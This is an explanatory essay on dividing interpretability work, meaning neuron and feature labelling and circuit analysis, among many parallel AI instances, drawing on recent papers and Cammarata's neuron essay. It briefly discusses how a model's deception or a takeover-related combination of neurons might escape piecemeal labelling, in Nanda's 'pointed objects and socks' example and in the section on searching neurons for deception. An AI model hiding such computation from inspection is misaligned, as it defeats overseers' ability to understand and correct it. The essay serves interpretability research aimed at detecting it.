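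Those results came from one explainer, GPT-4, which in 2023 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores rose when the explainer was more capable, and also when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron behaved on them. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation that may not hold on unfamiliar kinds of text.

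The run is close to ideal for dividing among many copies. At two minutes per neuron, double the time assumed in the earlier estimate for GPT-2, 1,000 copies would finish in just over ten hours once a program had collected the passages. Five rounds per neuron would take them about 51 hours. Adding copies would keep shortening the job until every neuron had its own copy, when the job would take as long as one neuron's loop. It would not improve the descriptions.

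### Agents that test their own labels

Better descriptions require more work on each neuron. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, replace the single pass with a series of small experiments. Their system, InterpAgent, starts with one or more candidate descriptions. For each candidate, it writes 12 texts that should activate the neuron or feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, then runs them through the model and records the activations. It scores each candidate on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal, examines where the candidates did worst, and writes revised ones. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the leading description has stabilized and no new counterexamples turn up.

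The test is much harder to pass with matched controls than with random text. One entry in a Gemma 2 model had the one-shot label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After refinement, every leading description mentioned informal French, which the first label had missed. For another entry, code and equations, medical research and other technical subjects all remained plausible, so the agent flagged the entry as polysemantic and reported the competing descriptions.

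The headline comparison is weaker evidence for refinement than it appears. The agent could refine each description up to four times, and the researchers then checked whether the original or a refined version ranked first. A refined version won for 64 per cent of entries with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet, though Claude handled only 60 entries. But with four revisions, a refined version would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance alone. The agent also chose its revisions using the same seven measures that determined the ranking. The French example is better evidence that refinement can help, because readers can see for themselves that the texts are in French.

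InterpAgent also helps when no one can list the work in advance. A user may want to know which entries concern Spanish or explosives, for example, without knowing where to look among many thousands. Its search component compares activations on different groups of prompts and proposes entries that separate the groups. A language model then rejects most of the proposals, keeping between 0.2 and 4 per cent. The search can't treat each entry entirely independently, because testing thousands of entries produces some false positives by chance. The program corrects its statistics across all of them, so whether one entry is shortlisted can depend on the results for the rest. This correction takes moments and hardly slows the copies down.

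Some labelling tasks don't require a written description. In one recent sweep, researchers took a chat model with 442,368 MLP neurons, pushed each neuron up and then down on its own, and asked the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, just under 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Slightly more replies were off-topic. Each push is a separate experiment, so a thousand AI instances could split the list without coordinating. But each result only shows how the model answers one question under one artificial push. A neuron that makes the model claim to be a pirate when forced up may have a different role in ordinary text.

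### High scores from untrained networks

Even if every label scores well, the labels may not describe anything the model has learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random, untrained weights and found that the resulting labels can also score well. The usual averages, such as the mean detection score, therefore often cannot show whether an autoencoder has picked up learned computation.

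One suggested explanation is that text already has a great deal of structure, which a random network largely preserves. The token *Quill* starts out with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and random layers scramble that list without erasing what makes it distinctive. An autoencoder can then find a direction that stands for *Quill*, an explainer can label it "the word *Quill*", and a scorer can use that label to predict the activations almost perfectly. The label correctly describes the input text but doesn't explain how a trained model completes a name.

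Despite this finding, labels of trained models still have some value, since some entries clearly do come from learned computation. But a catalogue's average score needs a baseline, which researchers can get by running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the network and seeing how much of the score remains. The two runs can happen in parallel, so the check uses more computing power but takes little extra time. It tests the catalogue as a whole, so an AI instance that sees only its own entry and that entry's score cannot perform it.

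### Cammarata's case for neurons

In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's neuron project and is now at Goodfire, argued that the field needs sparse autoencoders less than it thought. He claims that neurons are themselves interpretable building blocks, and that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, AI instances can divide up a model's neurons and start labelling them as soon as the model exists, without waiting for someone to train a sparse autoencoder.

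His most famous example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was a textbook case of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

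A related example is a whole circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on the network's architecture and the tools of the time. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many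 kinds of car, rather than the bundles of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

He thinks what remains is mostly a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain *iy*. Someone who saw only the passages that activate the trained neuron could easily call it polysemantic.

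In 2023 OpenAI's project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL interpretable by what Cammarata calls its "most generous measure". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, and reckons that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

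A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent models a neuron multiplies two numbers together, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input, $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that passes large positive values through almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero. The first factor is a gate, which is either more or less shut or open by some amount. The second can be positive or negative, so an open gate can give a strongly positive activation on some texts and a strongly negative one on others. A neuron might respond to shipwrecks at one end and to tax law at the other, and each pole would have one main job. The 90 per cent therefore counts half-neurons. If the two ends were unrelated in this respect, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one job at each end, and many of those would still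 have two jobs in all.

| Neurons examined | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Description scored at least 0.8 | about 0.3% |
| The same neurons, 2023 | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Sample of 500 in GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job at one pole | about 90% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the work is solid but partly overstated, and points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent. The two figures differ in the model, the thing counted and the standard for success. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better because the model is the same, and the sampling error is small, around four percentage points either way for 500 neurons. But the 2023 project measured how well a short description predicted activations,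 while the new figure is based on judgements of how many meanings a neuron has. A neuron can have a single meaning even if nobody could use that meaning to predict its activations accurately.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He explains that the share of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations, and that he included a rough number because early reviewers wanted one. He wants researchers to use AI systems to run experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", and he expects each explanation to narrow down the others as more neurons are explained. Critics thought the essay's conclusions went too far. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of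 top models' inner workings.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also worries about what neurons do in combination, which counting neurons with a single meaning would not reveal.

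The essay has examples that support both sides. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one job, though a stricter reader could call them three topics. He also describes a neuron in a frontier model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. The neuron looked polysemantic only because he didn't yet understand what it was responding to, and a copy that labelled it without decoding anything would have got it wrong.

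A clever person can usually find something that two things have in common, so a unifying description proves little unless it also predicts new cases. "V shape" does this well because it covers pool tables and bullet trains, which "cats and cars" would not, and excludes round objects. "Things connected with the age of steam" would be as well supported only if it predicted which steam-age texts activate the *Titanic* neuron and which do not. InterpAgent's matched controls provide this kind of test, and an agent can run it on one neuron without knowing anything about the others.

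Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of the dispute with measurements. The team studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and grouped each neuron's activity by its function, meaning which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team accepts that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that whether a neuron qualifies can depend on what counts as one concept. Under this standard, a copy needs data on a neuron's neighbours to decide how many functions the neuron has, but a program can collect those data before the copies start.

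They also tested whether weak activations can be left out. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's habit of giving strong activations the most weight. An average can hide large effects on a few rare texts, though, and those are the texts a safety researcher would most want to examine.

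Research agents wrote the descriptions in this study by running experiments on each neuron, and another model then tested them. Using a description, that model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this test easy, and a label as loose as "sea voyages" might pass for the *Titanic* neuron. A more demanding test ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. Among strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the method could have repaired at best. This is a better test than a correlation because it weights a label's mistakes by how much they affect the model's predictions. Agents could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, which would be unlikely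 if the labels had been fitted to a few accidental examples.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion by looking at neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name *John* both when the subject is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem to mix computer security and scripture, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention *John*, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

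Cammarata doubts that much in interpretability depends on where the line falls between one meaning and two, and that seems right for a researcher who studies a single neuron closely. The line matters more when thousands of copies each write part of the catalogue. If one copy labels weak activations and another ignores them, their counts of single-meaning neurons measure different things and can't be added up. Before the work starts, someone has to set the threshold, choose the passages and decide whether to describe inputs or outputs, then put these choices in every copy's briefing. Even then, a rule that suits one reader may fail another. If the copies describe only the strongest activations, a person who searches the finished catalogue for neurons that respond to steam engines will miss the *Titanic* neuron.

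## Whether a feature can be understood apart from the others

A label in a shared catalogue is useful only if it stays true whatever else the network is representing. If "surnames" describes an entry correctly in a crime story but not in a legal contract, the instance that wrote the label needed to know about more than its own entry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls activations decomposable if they consist of features whose meaning "is not dependent on the value of other features". Elhage, Hume and colleagues expect this property to be widespread and consider it the most important one a representation can have, because it lets a researcher reason about a network without holding all of it in mind. An instance that sees only one entry relies on this property even more.

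### What would make features independent

Activations would be easy to decompose if they were a plain sum of arrows, one for each feature present:

$$h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $d_1$ is the direction for feature 1, and $z_1$ is the strength of that feature. On any given token, nearly all features have a strength of zero. At *Quill*, the surname feature adds the same numbers to $h$ whether or not a "crime fiction" feature is also active. An AI instance could measure how far $h$ extends along the surname direction and ignore everything else.

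That measurement is exact only if the directions are at right angles, and under superposition they aren't. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features can share space because they seldom occur together. When several do, a copy can't read one feature correctly without working out which others are present.

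Even if a network's activations can be split perfectly into a sum of directions, people may not be able to describe each direction in words. In a discussion under the forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its writer treats these as separate hypotheses, since a network could mostly use features that people find very hard to understand. An AI instance assigned one of those features would have a genuine unit of work but couldn't write a useful explanation of it.

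Understanding features separately also requires that there be one right list of feature directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which there is one. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin a single word for the pair. The word saves space until they need to describe a tree in a field, which now takes two words, the new one and another for "without the pavement". The paper proves a general version of this. If a sparse dictionary of features rebuilds the activations exactly, and its features appear in every combination across the inputs, then any smaller dictionary that also rebuilds them exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. In that sense, the original list is the only efficient one.

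Chris Potts of Stanford, in his notes to a rap he wrote about the field's methods, thinks the conditions for a unique answer are unlikely to arise in practice. He also points out that the usual training penalty does not guarantee one. If a dictionary has one entry for surnames, with strength 6 on *Quill*, a dictionary that replaces it with two entries pointing the same way, each with strength 3, would rebuild the activations equally well. The penalty adds up the strengths, so it would be 6 for both dictionaries.

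### The list changes with the dictionary

Nobody knows whether there is a right list of features, or how long it would be. Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models in 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying "we don't have an estimate of how many features there are". An engineer chooses the number of entries before training a sparse autoencoder, and the choice affects what the entries stand for.

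The best-known effect is feature splitting, in which a general entry in a small dictionary, such as one for surnames, can be replaced in a larger dictionary by several narrower entries, such as Irish surnames and surnames in legal citations. A plan that gives each copy one entry therefore has to fix the dictionary's size first, which determines how many labels there are and how broad each one is. If researchers later train a larger dictionary, some old labels will no longer match anything in it.

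Peng and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries persist as the dictionary grows. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for comparison with other texts. They counted two entries as a match if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other, which is close in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the dictionaries of 4,096 entries, 73 per cent of entries for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. AI instances that had labelled all 4,096 entries could therefore keep about 2,900 labels as the dictionary grew and would have to redo roughly 1,200. Fewer entries persisted, 60 and 66 per cent, when the researchers matched them by when they were active instead of by direction. These are good results for dividing the work, but dictionaries for models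 that write text may be less stable.

In feature absorption, a general entry stays in the dictionary but does not activate on cases that a narrower entry covers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of an entry for words that start with L, which may not activate on *lion* because the dictionary has a separate entry for that word. In Peng and colleagues' 512-entry dictionary, the entry for words that begin with *a* was active on 96 per cent of the words that begin with *ab*. In their 2,048-entry dictionary, the corresponding entry was active on only 24 per cent of those words, and a new *ab* entry was active on 87 per cent.

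Absorption makes a true label misleading. A copy that read only the passages that activate the larger dictionary's *a* entry would label it "words that begin with *a*", and every passage it saw would fit. A copy that wrote its own test sentences would find that *about* and *absent* usually don't activate the entry, but it couldn't explain why without knowing about the *ab* entry, which is assigned to another copy. Anyone who wanted to detect all words that begin with *a* would have to combine several copies' entries. In safety research, an entry labelled "false statements" might similarly fail to activate on flattery because another entry covers flattery.

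Peng and colleagues found that the general *a* entry recovered as the dictionaries grew further, so the largest ones contained good entries for both the general and the specific case. The dip at intermediate sizes also disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries at once as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting active entries too tightly. If so, engineers could prevent much of it before any copy starts work.

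The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its seed, the setting that determines its random starting weights, and this is harder to fix. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. They counted a dictionary entry as shared if the other run had a close match both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction that rebuilds the activations. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of entries were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,072 entries, 30 per cent were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical run appeared in no other run.

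If 30 per cent of features recur in a second run, about 92,000 of the 131,072 copies assigned to the Llama dictionary would be labelling features that the second run would not have produced. Researchers could not tell which ones from the labels' scores. For example, one Pythia entry stood for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a high detection score of 0.87, but its closest counterpart in the other run stood for characters embedded in longer words. The Supreme Court entry is a real regularity in the model's activations, so a copy's work on it isn't wasted. But because the other run's catalogue has no such entry, either catalogue would leave out things the model represents even if all its labels were correct. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations, not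 as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

The amount of training data also changes the list. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of entries strictly matched the reference dictionary at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did at 50 million. Yet the smaller runs rebuilt the activations nearly as well, and their entries often got equally good or better description scores. A team could therefore label a dictionary trained on little data, get excellent scores throughout, and have a list that shares almost nothing with the one more data would have produced. The 29 per cent may understate the benefit of more data, though, because two full runs on identical data shared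 only 30 to 42 per cent of entries in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, though most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov's team did not require the detecting directions to match, and the choice of model and dictionary size probably matters too.

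The unstable entries were active less often and mostly concerned surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them also harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable entries, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. GPT-5 could tell stable entries from unstable ones with 88 per cent accuracy by reading only their descriptions. A plan could use this method to set doubtful entries aside without training dozens of dictionaries to find out which ones recur.

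Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, one person can describe every location on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and south-east. The two pairs share no direction, but both cover the same map. If some of a network's information is like this, a single entry is the wrong thing to give a copy, because the copy could describe "north-east" accurately and never learn that the choice of direction was arbitrary. It would be better to give each copy a whole group of entries that covers a region, and someone has to identify those groups first.

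Researchers can also pool entries from several runs and keep the ones that recur. The dictionary Gerasimov and colleagues built this way for GPT-2 reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Repeated training is expensive for larger models. Potts estimates that reproducing Google's published dictionaries for its Gemma models even once would cost more than $200,000 in training compute.

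Nick Cammarata's proposal to go back to neurons has the advantage of avoiding these problems, because the set of neurons in a finished model is fixed. But each neuron may still be impossible to understand apart from the others.

### How a network could represent who bit whom

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas (2024) describe a basic difficulty with sums of arrows in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A sum has no order, so it can record which features are present but not how they relate. For example, a plain sum cannot distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck.

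The same problem arises with "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Suppose a network represents a scene with four numbers, with *dog* as (1, 0, 0, 0) and *man* as (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding them gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for both sentences. The network needs some way to mark who did the biting, and Wattenberg and Viégas discuss one that uses two fixed transformations, $A$ and $B$:

$$r = Ax + By$$

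Here $x$ is the biter, $y$ is the one bitten, and $r$ is the representation of the pair. Let $A$ leave a list of numbers unchanged, and let $B$ move each number two places to the right.

| Sentence | Plain sum | $Ax + By$ |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The man bit the dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Now the two sentences differ, and a later layer can use the first number to determine whether the dog was the biter. A sparse autoencoder trained on many such scenes would probably find four entries, for the dog as biter, the man as biter, the dog as bitten and the man as bitten. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features, because two directions correspond to the same concept.

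Copies could still label these entries one at a time. A careless copy would write "dogs" for either dog entry, but a careful one that tried sentences in both orders would see that its entry is active only when the dog is bitten. But no copy with a single entry could discover that the two dog entries are related in the same way as the two man entries, and that relation, the transformation $B$, explains the whole list. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one transformation that pairs up a large number of redundant entries, which requires the full dictionary. A researcher who missed the relation and suppressed only one of the dog entries would remove dogs from one role and leave them in the other.

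With the same two transformations, a thousand concepts need 2,000 entries, which is manageable. A network might instead multiply the two lists together and store the result, giving each ordered pair of concepts its own direction. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would then be separate entries, and a thousand concepts could need a million entries. Many pairs would be too rare for an autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call such missing features "dark matter", and imagine a dictionary with entries for "inspiring" and "architecture" but none for inspiring architecture. They point to one published catalogue that had no general entry for English prepositions but had one for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, which is at least consistent with this kind of multiplication.

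A third possibility is that some directions have no meaning on their own, so a copy could not label them in isolation. Some experiments suggest that language models link two tokens by giving them similar tags, in the way that two database records share an ID number. In "the dog bit the man", *dog* and *bit* might carry one tag and *man* another. The tag could be close to random and differ from sentence to sentence, so it would be informative only because it matches another tag. A copy that studied the tag's direction would see activity on unrelated words and might well call it noise. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists compositional representation without features among the ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. A model that worked that way would have no list of features to divide among copies.

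Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and much of their analysis concerns idealised networks. If real models mostly use something like $A$ and $B$, dividing the work still makes sense, because the list grows only modestly and the relations can be added afterwards. If real models mostly use multiplication or tags, the copies would miss much of what a model represents about who did what to whom.

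### Nanda's socks and the number of pairs

Neel Nanda's concern about combinations is simpler and applies even if every neuron has a single meaning. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. If one copy labelled the first neuron "pointed objects" and another labelled the second "socks", both labels would be right and neither copy would have reason to raise an alarm.

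The danger would have to come from something later in the network that responds to the two together. The simplest version is a third neuron that adds the two activations and subtracts 1.5. If each activation is 1 when present, the result is 0.5 when both are on and negative otherwise, so the third neuron is active only on the combination. In principle, a copy assigned to the third neuron could find the combination while working alone. But if its sample has no text that contains both, the neuron stays inactive and gets no label. The response to the combination might also be spread over many neurons, each of which responds only slightly.

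To avoid relying on luck, researchers could test the pairs directly. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form

$$\frac{307{,}200 \times 307{,}199}{2} \approx 47.2 \text{ billion}$$

pairs. At two minutes a pair, 1,000 copies would need about 180 years. A million copies would need about two months, which some company might be willing to pay for. But three neurons can also matter together when no two of them do, and there are about 4.8 quadrillion triples. A million copies would take 18,000 years to get through them, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards.

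One reply is that few of these pairs are related, and a program can find likely candidates before any copy starts, for example by using the weights. Each neuron adds a direction to the residual stream and each later neuron responds to a direction in it, so the overlap between the two directions measures how strongly the first neuron can drive the second. Computing all those overlaps for GPT-2 XL takes tens of trillions of multiplications, which one modern chip can do quickly. If the program keeps each neuron's ten strongest inputs and pairs them up, there are 45 pairs per neuron, or about 14 million in all, and 1,000 copies could examine them in 19 days. If "pointed objects" and "socks" were both among the ten strongest inputs of a later neuron, some copy would look at the pair.

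However, the weights can be misleading. When directions overlap because of superposition, two neurons or features can have a sizeable connection that the network doesn't use. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and regard them as a central problem in moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about a model more broadly. If Cammarata is right that there is little superposition among neurons, the problem should be smaller for neurons than for dictionary entries, but nobody has settled that.

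Another way to choose which pairs of entries to examine is to look for entries that are active on the same token. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, only 64 of the 16,384 entries could be active on each token, which makes at most 2,016 active pairs out of 134 million possible ones. Many of these will be coincidences. Stable entries were active on about 0.44 per cent of tokens, so two unrelated ones would be active together about 190 times in ten million tokens. A useful filter therefore has to select pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. Peng and colleagues did something similar with a dictionary of 131,072 entries and found 114,762 pairs in which one entry is a more specific version of the other, such as "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". That is about one in 75,000 of the possible pairs, and 1,000 copies could examine all 114,762 in under four hours.

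So the reply works well for ordinary behaviour, where the pairs that matter occur often or have strong connections, but much less well for the case Nanda has in mind. A combination that matters only in some rare situation might never occur in the sample, so a co-activation filter would discard it. A weight filter doesn't depend on the sample, so it might keep the combination, but only if the connection is strong. Filtering by neurons is also less selective than filtering by dictionary entries, because many more neurons are active at once. In the model that Goodfire's companion paper studied, the team could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations with only a small loss in performance. If GPT-2 XL were similar, about 24,000 neurons would still be active on each token, forming nearly 290 million pairs.

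### The crossword argument

Cammarata thinks the connections between neurons help researchers. In the passages of his essay that thezvi quotes, he compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which each part a researcher works out constrains the rest. Although modern networks are enormous, he says their size makes the work easier in one respect, because larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each new explanation has to fit with more of its neighbours. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most.

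The neuron from the previous section that adds *John* to a model's predictions is an example. A copy that saw only the passages that activate this neuron would find computer security and scripture, and might give up. If the copy also knew that one of the neuron's inputs responds to a password-cracking program, that another responds to the Gospels, and that the neuron's output makes *John* more likely, only a few plausible explanations would remain. Comparing connected neurons could also catch wrong labels. If a copy labels a neuron "tax law" but all the neurons that drive it are labeled "shipwrecks", at least one of those labels is probably wrong.

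This makes the whole network more tractable but the tasks less independent. A copy can guess at an explanation of a neuron on its own, but to choose between its guesses as a crossword solver does, using the crossing letters, it needs other copies' results. A program can put data about a neuron's neighbours into every briefing in advance, but it can't include explanations of those neighbours until other copies have written them.

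Taking other neurons into account need not add much time. Copies could label all the neurons separately, receive their neighbours' labels and then revise their own. At two minutes a neuron, 1,000 copies would take about ten hours for each pass over GPT-2 XL, so three passes would take a little over 30. The larger change is in how errors spread. A mistake in a separate label affects only that label, but when labels depend on one another, a wrong label can lead to mistakes in related ones, and two wrong labels can agree with each other. Such mistakes can be found only by checking a whole group of labels together, for instance by testing whether they jointly predict what the network does.

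Cammarata's argument also affects which neurons to study first. He thinks "deception" is a useful first frame, but that the neurons behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that nobody will know without examining them. He would therefore explain the neurons first and then search them for deception. If he is right, a team that wants to know about one dangerous behaviour needs its copies to explain most of the neurons, not only those that seem relevant, before it gets its first answer.

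## Analysing circuits one component or one prompt at a time

In circuit analysis, a researcher starts from one behaviour and looks only for the components that produce it. This typically cuts the list of units to study from hundreds of thousands of neurons to a few dozen components. Each AI instance can study one component of a circuit, or take one prompt and work out how the model got from that text to its next word.

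### From a sentence to a circuit

The field's standard example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which a good next word is *Mary*, the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, predicts this word using 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Roughly, the circuit finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains.

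Three of the classes show how the heads depend on each other. At the second *John*, duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John* and record that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read that record and steer later heads away from *John*. Name-mover heads then attend mostly to *Mary* and copy it into the prediction.

Someone first chooses the task, writes the prompts and picks a measure of success, usually how far the model's score for *Mary* exceeds its score for *John*. These steps happen one after another, but they don't take long.

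Next, researchers find the components that matter, mostly by activation patching. They run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one that lacks the clue, for instance with *Anna* in place of the second *John*. Then they run the original again with one head's output swapped for its output on the altered sentence. If *Mary* loses much of its lead, the head matters. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 144 separate runs, which can happen in any order. Finding the connections between components is harder to divide. ACDC, a widely used program, prunes connections step by step, dropping those whose removal hardly changes the output, and each step starts from what the earlier ones left. Other programs estimate every component's effect at once from the model's gradients, which takes so little compute that there is little work left to divide.

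Those programs produce different lists. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two of them on six tasks and five models. For the same task, on average only 23 per cent of the components listed by either program were listed by both. Circuits that one of the programs found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56 per cent.

Some components have to be described partly by their effects on others, so a copy assigned one component may need to study several, even though describing components looks like the easiest stage to divide. For example, a copy that ablates an S-inhibition head will find that *Mary*'s lead shrinks, but ablating many other heads has the same effect. To learn that this head works by changing where the name movers attend, the copy has to examine the name movers too.

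Researchers then group the heads. This requires all the descriptions together, because putting heads in a class such as "name movers" means claiming that they do the same job. Finally, researchers test the circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues tested whether theirs reproduces the model's behaviour, whether it leaves anything out and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The results mostly supported their account but also pointed to gaps.

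### One agent for each component

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues built a system that divides the describing stage. They used six circuits that earlier researchers had found and explained, so the system did not have to choose a task or find components.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, studies each component separately. It receives 20 prompts from the task and the results of standard measurements on ten of them. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and orders more experiments, often on prompts it writes itself. For the sentence about Mary and John, it tried replacing the people with a company and its client to see whether the head needed human names. Besides activation patching, it can inspect which tokens a head attends to, look up the positions of tokens, and use the logit lens, which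 shows what next word the network would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. None of these tools measures how a change to one head affects another. When the agent is satisfied, it writes a short description of the component and summarises the evidence.

Claude Opus 4.1 then reads all the descriptions and sorts the components into groups, treating each token position separately. It runs no new experiments at this point, so the groups depend entirely on what the separate agents wrote.

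The team ran the component analysis three times for each task and the grouping five times for each analysis. The agents made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Another model, GPT-5, then tried to match each description to one of the human researchers' published explanations. The agents came fairly close to the experts but usually did not match them perfectly. A much simpler baseline, in which Claude wrote each description in a single pass from a fixed set of measurements on the component, also came fairly close. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a similar result with their agent for dictionary entries.

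The team then examined whether agreement with the experts was a good measure of accuracy, and found that some of the experts' own conclusions were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head put its greatest weight on the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. Scoring by agreement with the experts could therefore penalise an agent for reporting the head's behaviour accurately.

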